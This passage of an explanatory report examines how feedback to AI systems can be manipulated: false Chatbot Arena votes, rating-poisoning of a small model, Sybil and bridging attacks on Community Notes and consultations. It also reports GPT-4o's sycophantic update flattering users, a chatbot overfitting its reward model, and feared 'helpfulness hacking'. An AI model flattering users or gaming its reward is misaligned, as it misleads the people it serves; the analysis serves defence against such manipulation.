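World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, already issues credentials of this kind. It photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb and compares each new scan with those of people already enrolled. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop paying people for scans, on the grounds that payment could compromise their consent. A European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Services could build personhood credentials on such wallets, but people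 without the necessary documents or a suitable phone would need another way to get a credential.

People can also rent out their credentials. If 20,001 people each did so for $5, overturning the lead of 20,000 votes would cost about $100,000, roughly as much as with Japanese phone numbers. Renting credentials would be harder to keep secret, since the attacker would have to recruit thousands of people instead of buying numbers from a vendor.

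### Can a developer tell people from programs?

Attackers once had to write a separate set of believable answers for each false identity, which took time. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested a program that uses a language model to answer surveys on its own, in the character of an assigned person. The program passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, which researchers include to catch careless respondents. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

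A few such respondents could change a close result. In a consultation where 510 people favour one policy and 490 another, 21 false answers for the second policy would reverse the outcome. Filters for careless labelers wouldn't help, because the false answers would look more careful than many real ones.

Westwood's experiment shows what a program can do but doesn't measure how many respondents are programs. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could cause problems for surveys, but argue that Westwood and two later papers overstate the case and confuse separate risks. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found chatbots were not yet infiltrating the data. Two of the study's authors and one of Rothschild's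 co-authors work for Prolific, which recruits survey participants and so has a commercial interest in the findings. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher not involved in the study, called it rigorous but warned that coordinated fraud by humans, some of them using language models, is a broader problem.

Who controls the answers also matters for a shared AI. A participant who asks a chatbot to put their own opinion into words still counts once, and the opinion may be sincere. A person who runs 21 invented participants is carrying out a Sybil attack, even if they type every answer by hand. A test for machine-written text would flag the participant who used the chatbot but miss the attacker who typed by hand.

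A developer can invite people by name from a population register instead of letting anyone sign up. This prevents people from gaining a second vote by opening another account, but an invited person can still have a chatbot answer the questions.

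## Have the feedback channels of deployed AI systems been manipulated?

In 2016, some users deliberately got Microsoft's deployed chatbot Tay to post racist remarks. The evidence about newer systems is mostly experimental. Researchers have shown that false votes could change a copy of Arena's ranking, and that a few hundred ratings can change what a small model says after laboratory training. OpenAI and Meta have described real problems with user ratings, but they attribute them to flaws in what the ratings measure, not to a manipulation campaign.

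### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, in March 2016. According to CNN (2016), Tay was essentially one central program that people could talk to through Twitter, Kik or GroupMe, and it picked up new language from those conversations. In less than a day it was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. Microsoft suspended Tay's Twitter account within 16 hours of the release, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets (AI Incident Database).

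Microsoft had built filters into its chatbot Tay and tested it with varied groups of users. It blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. CNN explains that users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they wrote, and that some also tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. Repeating a user's words involves no learning, so the episode is weaker evidence that users can retrain a chatbot than it first appears.

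The people who goaded Tay probably wanted a spectacle rather than an assistant they would use, so their behavior was closer to sabotage than to strategic misreporting. They also saw results immediately. In contrast, a thumbs-up in ChatGPT can change the underlying model only when OpenAI trains a new version, and the company released just five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Anyone trying to steer such a model through ratings has to wait for an update and doesn't know whether the ratings were used.

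### False votes in a copy of Chatbot Arena

Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many false votes it would take to move a model in Arena's ranking. Both teams ran their attacks on copies of the ranking, built from about 1.7 million past votes, to avoid corrupting the real one.

Arena hides the names of the two models until after the vote, so someone who wants to promote a model must first recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that simple classifiers could do this from the wording, with more than 95 percent accuracy for most of the 22 models it covers. In the paper's simulations, the attacker voted only when the chosen model seemed to be one of the two.

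| Change in the chosen model's rank | False votes | Contests entered |
|---|---|---|
| 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Within the top five, moving a model up or down one place took fewer than 1,000 votes in six of the eight possible cases. The third-placed model was hard to push down partly because it already had more than 77,000 votes. The attacker has to enter far more contests than the number of votes needed, because each of the 129 models appears in only about one contest in 65.

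Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also raise a chosen model's rank by voting in contests that don't include it. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes together, so a vote between two models also affects how they compare with a third. Suppose the chosen model has won 60 of its 100 contests against a weak opponent, and a rival it has never met ranks just above it, having won 61 of 100 against the same opponent. Two false votes for the weak opponent against the rival change the rival's record to 61 wins and 41 losses. That is a worse ratio than 60 to 40, so the chosen model moves ahead.

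In the main simulations, 20,000 false votes raised the chosen model by about ten places when the attacker voted in every contest, and by about four when the attacker voted only in contests that included that model. The model rose by five or six places even if it never came up. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models wrote the answers. When half the contests stayed anonymous, the gain fell to between four and six places. Adding up to 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place on average.

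The studies' headline figures, roughly a thousand votes in the first and hundreds in the second, are hard to compare because the first counts only votes on the chosen model, while Min and colleagues, in the second, count every contest the attacker takes part in. By that measure, the changes in the table took between 10,000 and 206,000 votes. The second study's claim about hundreds of votes also seems inconsistent with its main tests, which use 20,000. The models in those tests started from around 92nd place, so the results are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could reach the top.

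### Arena's defences

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts the cost of attacking an undefended ranking at $440, nearly all of it for training the classifiers. But Arena already had bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and a system for detecting malicious users. After the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, Arena began adding logins and reCAPTCHA puzzles.

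Another possible defense is to reject prompts that someone has used before. An attacker would then need a new prompt and a new classifier for each contest, at a cost of about $2.20. Pushing the top model down one place would cost about $77,000.

Detecting dishonest voters is harder. A statistical test can flag accounts whose votes differ too much from other people's. In the simulations, it caught attackers who voted at random in contests without the chosen model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those contests. Arena could catch them by publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for accounts whose votes follow the alterations, but this would misinform everyone else who reads the ranking.

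Min and colleagues tried a filter that discards votes against a model that usually beats its opponent. Even at the strictest setting, the attacker gained six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes. If 75 percent of people prefer one model to another, a filter set at 70 percent removes the votes of the other 25 percent.

Arena stated in a note printed with the first study that it wasn't aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is evidence against large, clumsy attacks, but the simulations suggest that careful ones would look like ordinary voting. The studies can't show whether a real attack would succeed, because neither team tested its false votes against Arena's live defences. Only the first step, recognising a model's answers, has been tried on the real platform, where classifiers built by Min and colleagues recognised 328 of 360 answers from three models.

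A successful attack could affect training as well as the ranking, because Arena shares some of its conversation data with developers.

### One user's ratings in a laboratory

The Arena studies concern a ranking, while *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led study, tested whether one ordinary user could change a model's answers to everyone else. Such a user can write messages and rate the replies, but can't write the replies or edit the training data. The simulated user therefore prompted the model so that it sometimes gave a false or harmful answer, then upvoted that answer.

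The researchers worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked their results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers.

They first measured how much this kind of training could change if an attacker had direct access to the training data. The model then chose the false statement in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 percent of open answers. These figures are an upper bound and don't describe what a user could do. The results for an ordinary user were lower:

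| What the user promoted | Chosen from two options | Given in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect at this scale |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect at this scale |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The ratings barely affected the model's general ability. In the experiment with the invented animal, its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60 percent.

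The open-ended answers matter most, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. When asked an open question about the invented animal or the financial news, the model reverted to its earlier training. In a preliminary run in which 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were tainted, it gave the false content 16 percent of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it and the ratings only had to make it more likely.

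The training method also made a large difference. With Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of only 11 percent on multiple-choice questions, measured against the model before training, and 5 percent in open answers. This is much weaker than their main results, although they call it comparable.

They also varied the amount of clean data and found that success depended mainly on the number of tainted examples, as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. With 100 tainted examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time. But a real developer may dilute one user's ratings much more. Among the million examples behind Meta's model of Love reactions, 200 tainted ones would be one in 5,000, a much smaller share than the one in 100 that this experiment covered.

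Developers also select the data they use. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta groups similar prompts and removes near-duplicates before training its social chatbots. Meta also limits each chatbot character to 3 percent of the conversations. Its stated aim is to keep the data varied, but these steps would probably also remove many of the repetitive messages that such an attack relies on. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. The experiment shows that ratings can teach a small model more than tone, but it doesn't show that one person could do the same to ChatGPT.

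### What happened when OpenAI trained on ratings

A campaign to manipulate user ratings could work only if developers use them, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the principles in its Model Spec. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 gave these ratings a larger role, with bad results.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours.

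OpenAI's update combined a reward signal from users' ratings with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the users who tried the model liked it.

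That trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same ratings used in training. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained to earn their approval will also score well with a new group of users. OpenAI has since promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on user signals

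Meta reached a more cautious conclusion about its social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, gives four reasons why predictions of users' reactions were too easy to exploit for direct use in training:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. The prediction model therefore favours long answers over questions.
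- They tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the model learns to favour flattery and farewells, as happened with Love reactions.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. The model can predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation without judging the answer.
- It pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

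Meta relies mainly on trained annotators to judge its chatbot's answers. It also predicts whether users would give an answer a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but it uses these predictions only as extra scores when selecting answers for the chatbot to imitate. User ratings therefore still have some influence, but if a group distorted them, its preferred answers would also have to meet the annotators' standards.

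### Sincere ratings can still mislead

Both companies' problems could have arisen without anyone misreporting, since a user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may simply have enjoyed it. The mistake is to treat that enjoyment as a judgment about how the assistant should behave towards everyone. A strategyproof rule wouldn't correct this, so developers need to ask better questions, draw on other sources of judgment and test for known faults.

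Praise used as a tactic is a less clear case of manipulation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied user messages in two large collections of real chatbot conversations, one of them from Chatbot Arena. Messages that led to an answer the user praised were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen messages. The researchers read them and found that users often praised a chatbot for going along with an improper request. In the Arena conversations, many of these users were trying to get around the chatbot's safety rules and used praise to encourage it to continue.

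Such praise may be calculated, but the user is trying to influence the next reply and doesn't need to change the model for other people. But a developer who later treats the praise as a sign of a good answer rewards the model for breaking its own rules, just as a deliberate campaign might. In their training experiments, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. Training a model on what people complained about improved its answers to short test questions, but not to longer and more complex ones.

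### How visible would a campaign be?

The accounts from OpenAI and Meta describe no organised attempt to steer a leading model through its training feedback, and the study by Hillel and colleagues used simulated users. The lack of a reported attempt in these sources is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because such a campaign would be much harder to detect than the attack on Tay, whose replies appeared on Twitter within minutes.

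Outsiders can examine some of Arena's votes. Both teams of researchers built their copies of the ranking from past votes that anyone could download. Only the developer of a private chatbot knows who rated it and which ratings were used in training. Everyone else sees only a new version of the model, in which the effect of a campaign would be mixed with many other changes.

How easy a campaign is to detect would also depend on its aim. OpenAI released the sycophantic update before it recognised the problem, even though the sycophancy affected conversations on every subject. A campaign to have an assistant recommend one product or disparage one local politician would change only a tiny share of its answers. Tests of general ability would probably miss it, since scores on such tests hardly changed in the MIT experiment.

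A developer that collects several kinds of feedback can also look for manipulation by comparing them. When Meta tested the twelfth version of its social chatbot, a reward model scored it higher than the previous version in 70.7 percent of comparisons on conversations with the public, but in only 43.7 percent on internal ones. In the live tests that followed, users' depth of engagement was 2.9 percent lower than with the previous version. Meta concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to quirks of the reward model, and it now treats such a gap as a warning. A campaign of misreporting among public users could produce a similar gap between their ratings and the judgments of trained annotators, but an honest difference in taste could too. The developer would have to examine the accounts behind the ratings to tell which it was.

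## Does requiring agreement between opposed groups resist manipulation?

Extra votes for one opinion usually come from people, or false accounts, on the same side. A developer could therefore use bridging-based ranking, which counts support for an answer only when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call its most common signal "diverse approval". An answer liked by 25 people in each of two opposed camps would rank above one liked by 60 people in a single camp.

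The best-studied example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes to decide which ones everybody sees. Meta uses the same core method, and TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar features.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021. At first, a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that outside researchers found open to coordinated abuse. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe its replacement. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the formula predicts each one:

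predicted rating = global mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Raters don't state their politics. The algorithm finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings at once, so raters who like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers. X shows a note to everyone if its helpfulness score reaches 0.40.

Suppose half the raters have a viewpoint of +0.5 and half −0.5, the global mean is 0.3 and everyone's leniency is 0. One side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0. If h is the note's helpfulness and w its viewpoint, then

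0.3 + h + 0.5w = 1 and 0.3 + h − 0.5w = 0.

The solution is a helpfulness of h = 0.2 and a viewpoint of w = 1, so the note stays hidden. If both sides rate a note 1, its helpfulness is 0.7 and its viewpoint is 0, and X shows it. The size of each side makes no difference here. With 90 supporters on one side and 10 opponents on the other, the first note's helpfulness would still be 0.2, although the note would have passed the 84 percent rule.

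The real algorithm also penalises large values for helpfulness and viewpoint, so that a few ratings don't affect its estimates too much. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so when only one side has rated a note, the algorithm attributes much of the support to shared viewpoint. In this example, unanimous support from one side gives a note a helpfulness of about 0.3, however many people on that side rate it.

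Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, surveyed users to see whether the new formula chose better notes. People who saw its notes were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that passed the 84 percent rule, the reduction was 22 percent. Republicans in particular found the new formula's notes more helpful. The researchers had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so it may have exaggerated the effect of the one they chose. In a later survey, that algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 26 percent. The researchers also claimed that bridging gives "some inherent resistance" to manipulation, but they didn't test this.

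### More votes or better-placed votes

Whether bridging is harder to manipulate than a majority vote depends on which side the attacker's accounts appear to be on. Suppose 50 people on one side rate a note "helpful" and 50 on the other rate it "not helpful". The table shows how many extra "helpful" ratings would get it published, with the same numbers as above and no penalties.

| Rule | Accounts on the note's own side | Accounts that pass for the other side |
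|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | 1 |
| 84 percent "helpful" | 213 | 213 |
| Bridging | No number is enough | 34 |

Bridging stops a campaign that only adds people who share the same opinion. It resists accounts that look like opponents better than a simple majority does but worse than the 84 percent rule, because support from the other side is scarce and so counts for more.

Bridging also lets one side block a note. If all 100 people find a note helpful, 31 people on the same side can hide it by switching to "not helpful". It would take 50 people to hide it under a simple majority rule, if a tie isn't enough to publish, and only 17 under the 84 percent rule.

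The formula also gives people a reason to misreport on notes they don't care about. It estimates a rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, so someone who praises a few harmless notes from the other side can make their later support look more like agreement between the two sides. No single rating would reveal this, since each could be sincere.

### Accounts that pose as opponents

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, examined how much a coordinated group could exploit this. The group's accounts first build rating histories that place them on different sides, then all support the same note. In a simulation, 100 invented accounts that each rated 100 existing notes received viewpoint scores spread from −0.4 to 0.4.

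The researchers then used X's public records, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes by January 2025. For notes less than two weeks old, they calculated how many well-placed ratings would raise each note's score to 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes with a score below | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
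| −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The headline result is that up to 10.7 percent of below-median notes could be pushed over the threshold, but this assumes viewpoints as extreme as those of some real users, which the simulated accounts didn't reach. For the range they did reach, the figure is 7.0 percent. A group this small could often push through notes that had almost qualified, but not notes that people had clearly rejected. The same method can also remove a published note, often with only a handful of ratings.

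Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose ten people with a viewpoint of −0.5 all rate a note "helpful". With the published penalties applied once per rating, its score is 0.29, because the algorithm attributes much of their support to shared viewpoint. Then someone with a more extreme viewpoint on the same side, −1, rates it "not helpful". If shared viewpoint explained the support, this person should have liked the note even more, so the algorithm now attributes more of the support to the note itself, and the score rises to 0.52. A "helpful" rating from the same person would have raised it only to 0.34.

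Those figures are for the core formula alone, and X has further safeguards. It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but manipulators who have already spread their accounts across the scale can easily meet this condition.

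X asks some contributors to rate particular notes. As part of the study, it added a defence that calculates a separate score from these requested ratings. If this score differs too much from the overall score, X doesn't show the note. Attackers can choose which notes to rate, but not which ones X asks them to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings from ten accounts cost about $30, mostly for phone plans, and that asking a random 1 percent of users would multiply the cost by a hundred. That estimate comes from a formula rather than a trial against attackers, and a company or government could still afford $3,000.

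Four of the seven researchers work for xAI on Community Notes, and a fifth was an intern there. They were well placed to fix the problem, but they also have an interest in showing that the system is sound. Their calculation has errors in both directions. It leaves out the extra ratings that a published note attracts, which might get a poor note taken down again. But a better choice of accounts and ratings might achieve the same result with fewer of both.

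### Raters who suppress helpful notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied manipulation with the opposite aim, keeping helpful notes hidden. Nobody knows which real notes are helpful or which real raters are honest, so they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known qualities. They matched the mix and distribution of ratings to X's data and ran X's published algorithm on the simulated ratings.

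Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm often failed to publish more than 40 percent of the helpful notes. The researchers then added bad raters, who rated notes "not helpful" when they saw that the notes were helpful enough to publish. When about 12 percent of raters did this consistently, without any coordination, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes, and everything it did publish was unhelpful.

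Coordinated bad raters lied only about notes with a particular slant. They had to make up about 20 percent of raters to suppress all the helpful notes they targeted, and they hardly affected other notes. Fewer bad raters were needed if honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side. Suppressing 90 percent of the targeted notes took between 5 and 19 percent of raters, depending on the conditions.

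X's algorithm includes a filter that should catch such people by removing raters who disagree with the final verdict on more than a third of the notes that count for the test. But once bad raters are numerous enough to change the verdicts, their ratings match the results and the filter keeps them. The filter also gives honest raters a reason to guess what others will say, because someone with unusual opinions may lose their influence. Wojcik and colleagues limited the copying of verdicts by judging raters only on ratings made before a note's verdict was published. In their data, this filter and a similar one for people who wrote poor notes removed about half of all raters.

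### Ten accounts or a tenth of the raters?

The two studies seem to differ on how many people an attack takes. Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten ratings can be enough, while 5 percent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be more than 57,000 people.

| | Selvam and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by ordinary users | Real | Simulated |
| Attackers' aim | Mainly to publish one chosen note | To hide many helpful notes |
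| Which notes attackers rate | Any they choose | The same mix as other raters |
| Attackers' viewpoints | Prepared in advance | Left to chance |

The main difference between the two studies is whether attackers can choose which notes to rate. The simulated notes have about 92 ratings each on average, so 12 percent of raters means roughly 11 false ratings per note, close to the number that Selvam and colleagues found. The attackers in Truong's study need to be a large share of the whole community because they don't concentrate on a few notes.

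Both results depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. Selvam and colleagues let the attacker choose the most effective viewpoint for each rating, although small errors in these viewpoints rarely added more than one to the number of ratings needed. Truong and colleagues assume that bad raters can recognise a helpful note and are willing to lie about it every time. When bad raters lied only about 70 percent of the time, they had to make up more than 20 percent of all raters to cause a breakdown. Neither team tested an attack on the live system, so the studies show what the algorithm would allow but not how often anyone has done it.

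### Finding consensus on rules for AI

Public consultations can use bridging too. Polis, an open-source tool, lets participants write short statements and vote on each other's. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains that the software turns the votes into a two-dimensional map and sorts people into groups that vote alike. Its measure of agreement, group-informed consensus, favours statements likely to win approval both inside and outside any given group, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025).

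vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan, used Polis to map opinion groups on AI governance. Participants then discussed the five statements that had divided people most, as *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports. Anthropic also used Polis when it collected principles for a model from the public.

A simpler measure, max-min agreement, ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes its use with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Suppose a consultation has a group of 90 people and a group of 10.

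| | Approval in the large group | Approval in the small group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82% |
| Statement 2 | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% |

A simple count favours statement 1, but max-min agreement favours statement 2, which has 70 percent support in both groups. This protects the small group only if outsiders can't join it. Seven new accounts could join by voting like its members on other matters. If they then approve statement 1 and reject statement 2, the small group's approval becomes 8 of 17 for statement 1 and 7 of 17 for statement 2. Statement 1 then wins because of false votes that appear to come from the group they harm.

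Organisers can make this harder by defining the groups in advance, for instance by nationality, and checking who belongs to each. They then have to decide which divisions matter, whereas Polis finds them in the votes. But the groups that Polis finds depend partly on its method. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* points out that the technique behind Polis's map wasn't designed for yes-or-no data.

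### Training a model on community feedback

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using bridging to train language models to write notes. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, and it would have three steps:

1. A reward model learns to predict how various types of raters would rate a draft.
2. The system uses these predicted ratings to estimate the draft's helpfulness score in the Community Notes formula.
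3. Training makes the language model more likely to write drafts with high scores.

Under the proposal from Li and colleagues, a draft note that only one side likes would earn little reward, however large that side is. In ordinary RLHF, a majority of labelers can outvote a minority. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones X shows. Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, present the proposal as a research agenda and have no training results yet.

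Manipulation could do more damage in training than in the choice of a single note. Accounts that pose as opponents would mislead the reward model about what the other side accepts, and this error would carry over to every draft the model scores. Li and colleagues therefore want platforms to check that raters are distinct people, limit each account's influence and look for coordination. They also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes that win support from both sides but aren't accurate. Checks on raters wouldn't prevent this, because honest people can also be persuaded.

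*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also describes a method called "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback", but this one doesn't require agreement between opposed groups. Its feedback consists of which papers other researchers cite, so researchers in one camp could raise a paper's citations without any support from their critics.

An assistant has to respond to every question, even if only to refuse, whereas X can show nothing when a note doesn't have the status "helpful". Only 7.9 percent of the notes in the data that Selvam and colleagues used had that status. The developer of an assistant must choose a default for cases where the two sides don't agree, and anyone who likes that default has a reason to prevent agreement. On the question of household chemicals, people who want refusals could rate every answer badly if they knew that the assistant would refuse without cross-group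 support.

### Bland answers and shared prejudices

People who disagree about most things may still agree on vague or trivial statements. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that bridging could reward shallow content such as cat memes, and ask what "bridging-bait" would look like. In a consultation, "AI should be safe and respectful" could win broader agreement than any specific rule on refusals. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) suggests giving more weight to agreement on the issues that matter most in the discussion. That would favour the specific rule, but would also give campaigners a reason to make their own issue look more important.

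This objection is weaker for Community Notes, where each note responds to a particular post. The notes in the Twitter surveys changed what people believed, so at least some of them had substance. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the formula might work well only on trivial subjects, though they report that it also found good notes on disputed political and health topics.

The risk is greater in training, because a model can try many more wordings than human writers would. Li and colleagues expect that a model rewarded only for its predicted score would end up writing in a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding it for new approaches to research or framing.

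Agreement across a divide can also rest on a shared prejudice. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of people on the left and right who look down on the same disadvantaged minority. Community Notes places everyone on a single scale, which mostly reflects political orientation, so a minority whose members are spread across that scale can't block anything as a group. The screen-reader users in the earlier example would be such a minority. If tables and emoji were popular on both the left and the right, they would count as agreement, even though these users couldn't read the answers.

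More scales might help, but in the early Birdwatch data, adding a second hardly improved the predictions. Selvam and colleagues add that extra scales might pick up differences in tone or humour, so that a note would need support from both people who like jokes and people who don't. A developer who wants to protect screen-reader users would do better to define them as a group in advance and ask for their approval separately.

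## Can organised campaigns capture public consultations on AI behaviour?

Organised campaigns have flooded public consultations that anyone could join. The main consultations on AI behaviour have mostly avoided this by choosing who takes part. That makes it hard for a campaign to send in supporters, but it leaves a lot of power with the people who run the process.

### Whom developers have asked

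*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a consultation that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran in 2023. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries. The researchers ranked these by Polis's measure of agreement across opinion groups and reworded the top ones as instructions for training.

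The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their written principles, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the two sets overlapped, but the public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

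In its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI compared how participants ranked chatbot answers with how a reasoning model applying the existing Spec ranked them. The two agreed about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content as a result.

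In January 2026, OpenAI released a dataset called CoVal, based on criteria that the same participants had written and rated.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | CoVal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | The 2025 participants, plus 297 new people in a follow-up test |
| Recruitment | Survey company; only people with some familiarity with generative AI | Closed sample; only people who could read English | Same initial sample as in 2025 |
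| How input was combined | Ranking by agreement across opinion groups | Researchers and a reasoning model turned disagreements into proposals | Average ratings, with more weight for criteria that more people rated |
| Result | An experimental model | Changes to the Model Spec | A public dataset for comparing models |
| Obstacles to capture | Closed sample, moderation, merging of similar statements | Closed sample, prompts chosen in advance, internal review | Closed sample, removal of unusable criteria, test with new people |

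A sample of a thousand people can produce few judgments on any one question. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* lists 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 items from OpenAI's 2025 consultation, or about 17 per item, so each person who judged an item contributed about 6 percent of its judgments. But if OpenAI assigned the items at random, an organiser would have needed about 59 people in the sample to expect one of them to judge a particular item.

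The scoring formula in CoVal also rewards exaggeration. As Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, explain, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add criteria of their own, which nobody else rated. In the fuller version of the dataset, each criterion has a weight equal to

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. One person can give a new criterion the same weight by writing it and rating it 10. If their honest rating would be 6, exaggerating raises the weight from 6 to 10. Hitzig and colleagues offer the scores as a way to study models, so an exaggerated rating wouldn't change a chatbot unless a developer later trained it on the scores.

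OpenAI has also sought comments from people outside its samples. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and respect for people's autonomy. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company invited the public to comment on these values and the trade-offs between them. Government agencies have much more experience with open consultations, and some of it is discouraging.

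### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

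Much of the money came from Broadband for America, an industry group that wanted the repeal. It spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That works out at about 49 cents each. Another 7.7 million came from one 19-year-old college student in California, who supported net neutrality and used automated software and invented identities. (The Daily Beast's *NY AG Letitia James says FCC got 22 million comments* gives the student's total.)

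The industry group's comments came through lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketing. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of them agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, four years after the consultation. Three more companies agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, and the attorney general's office found that their comments had used the identities of millions of consumers without consent, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law.

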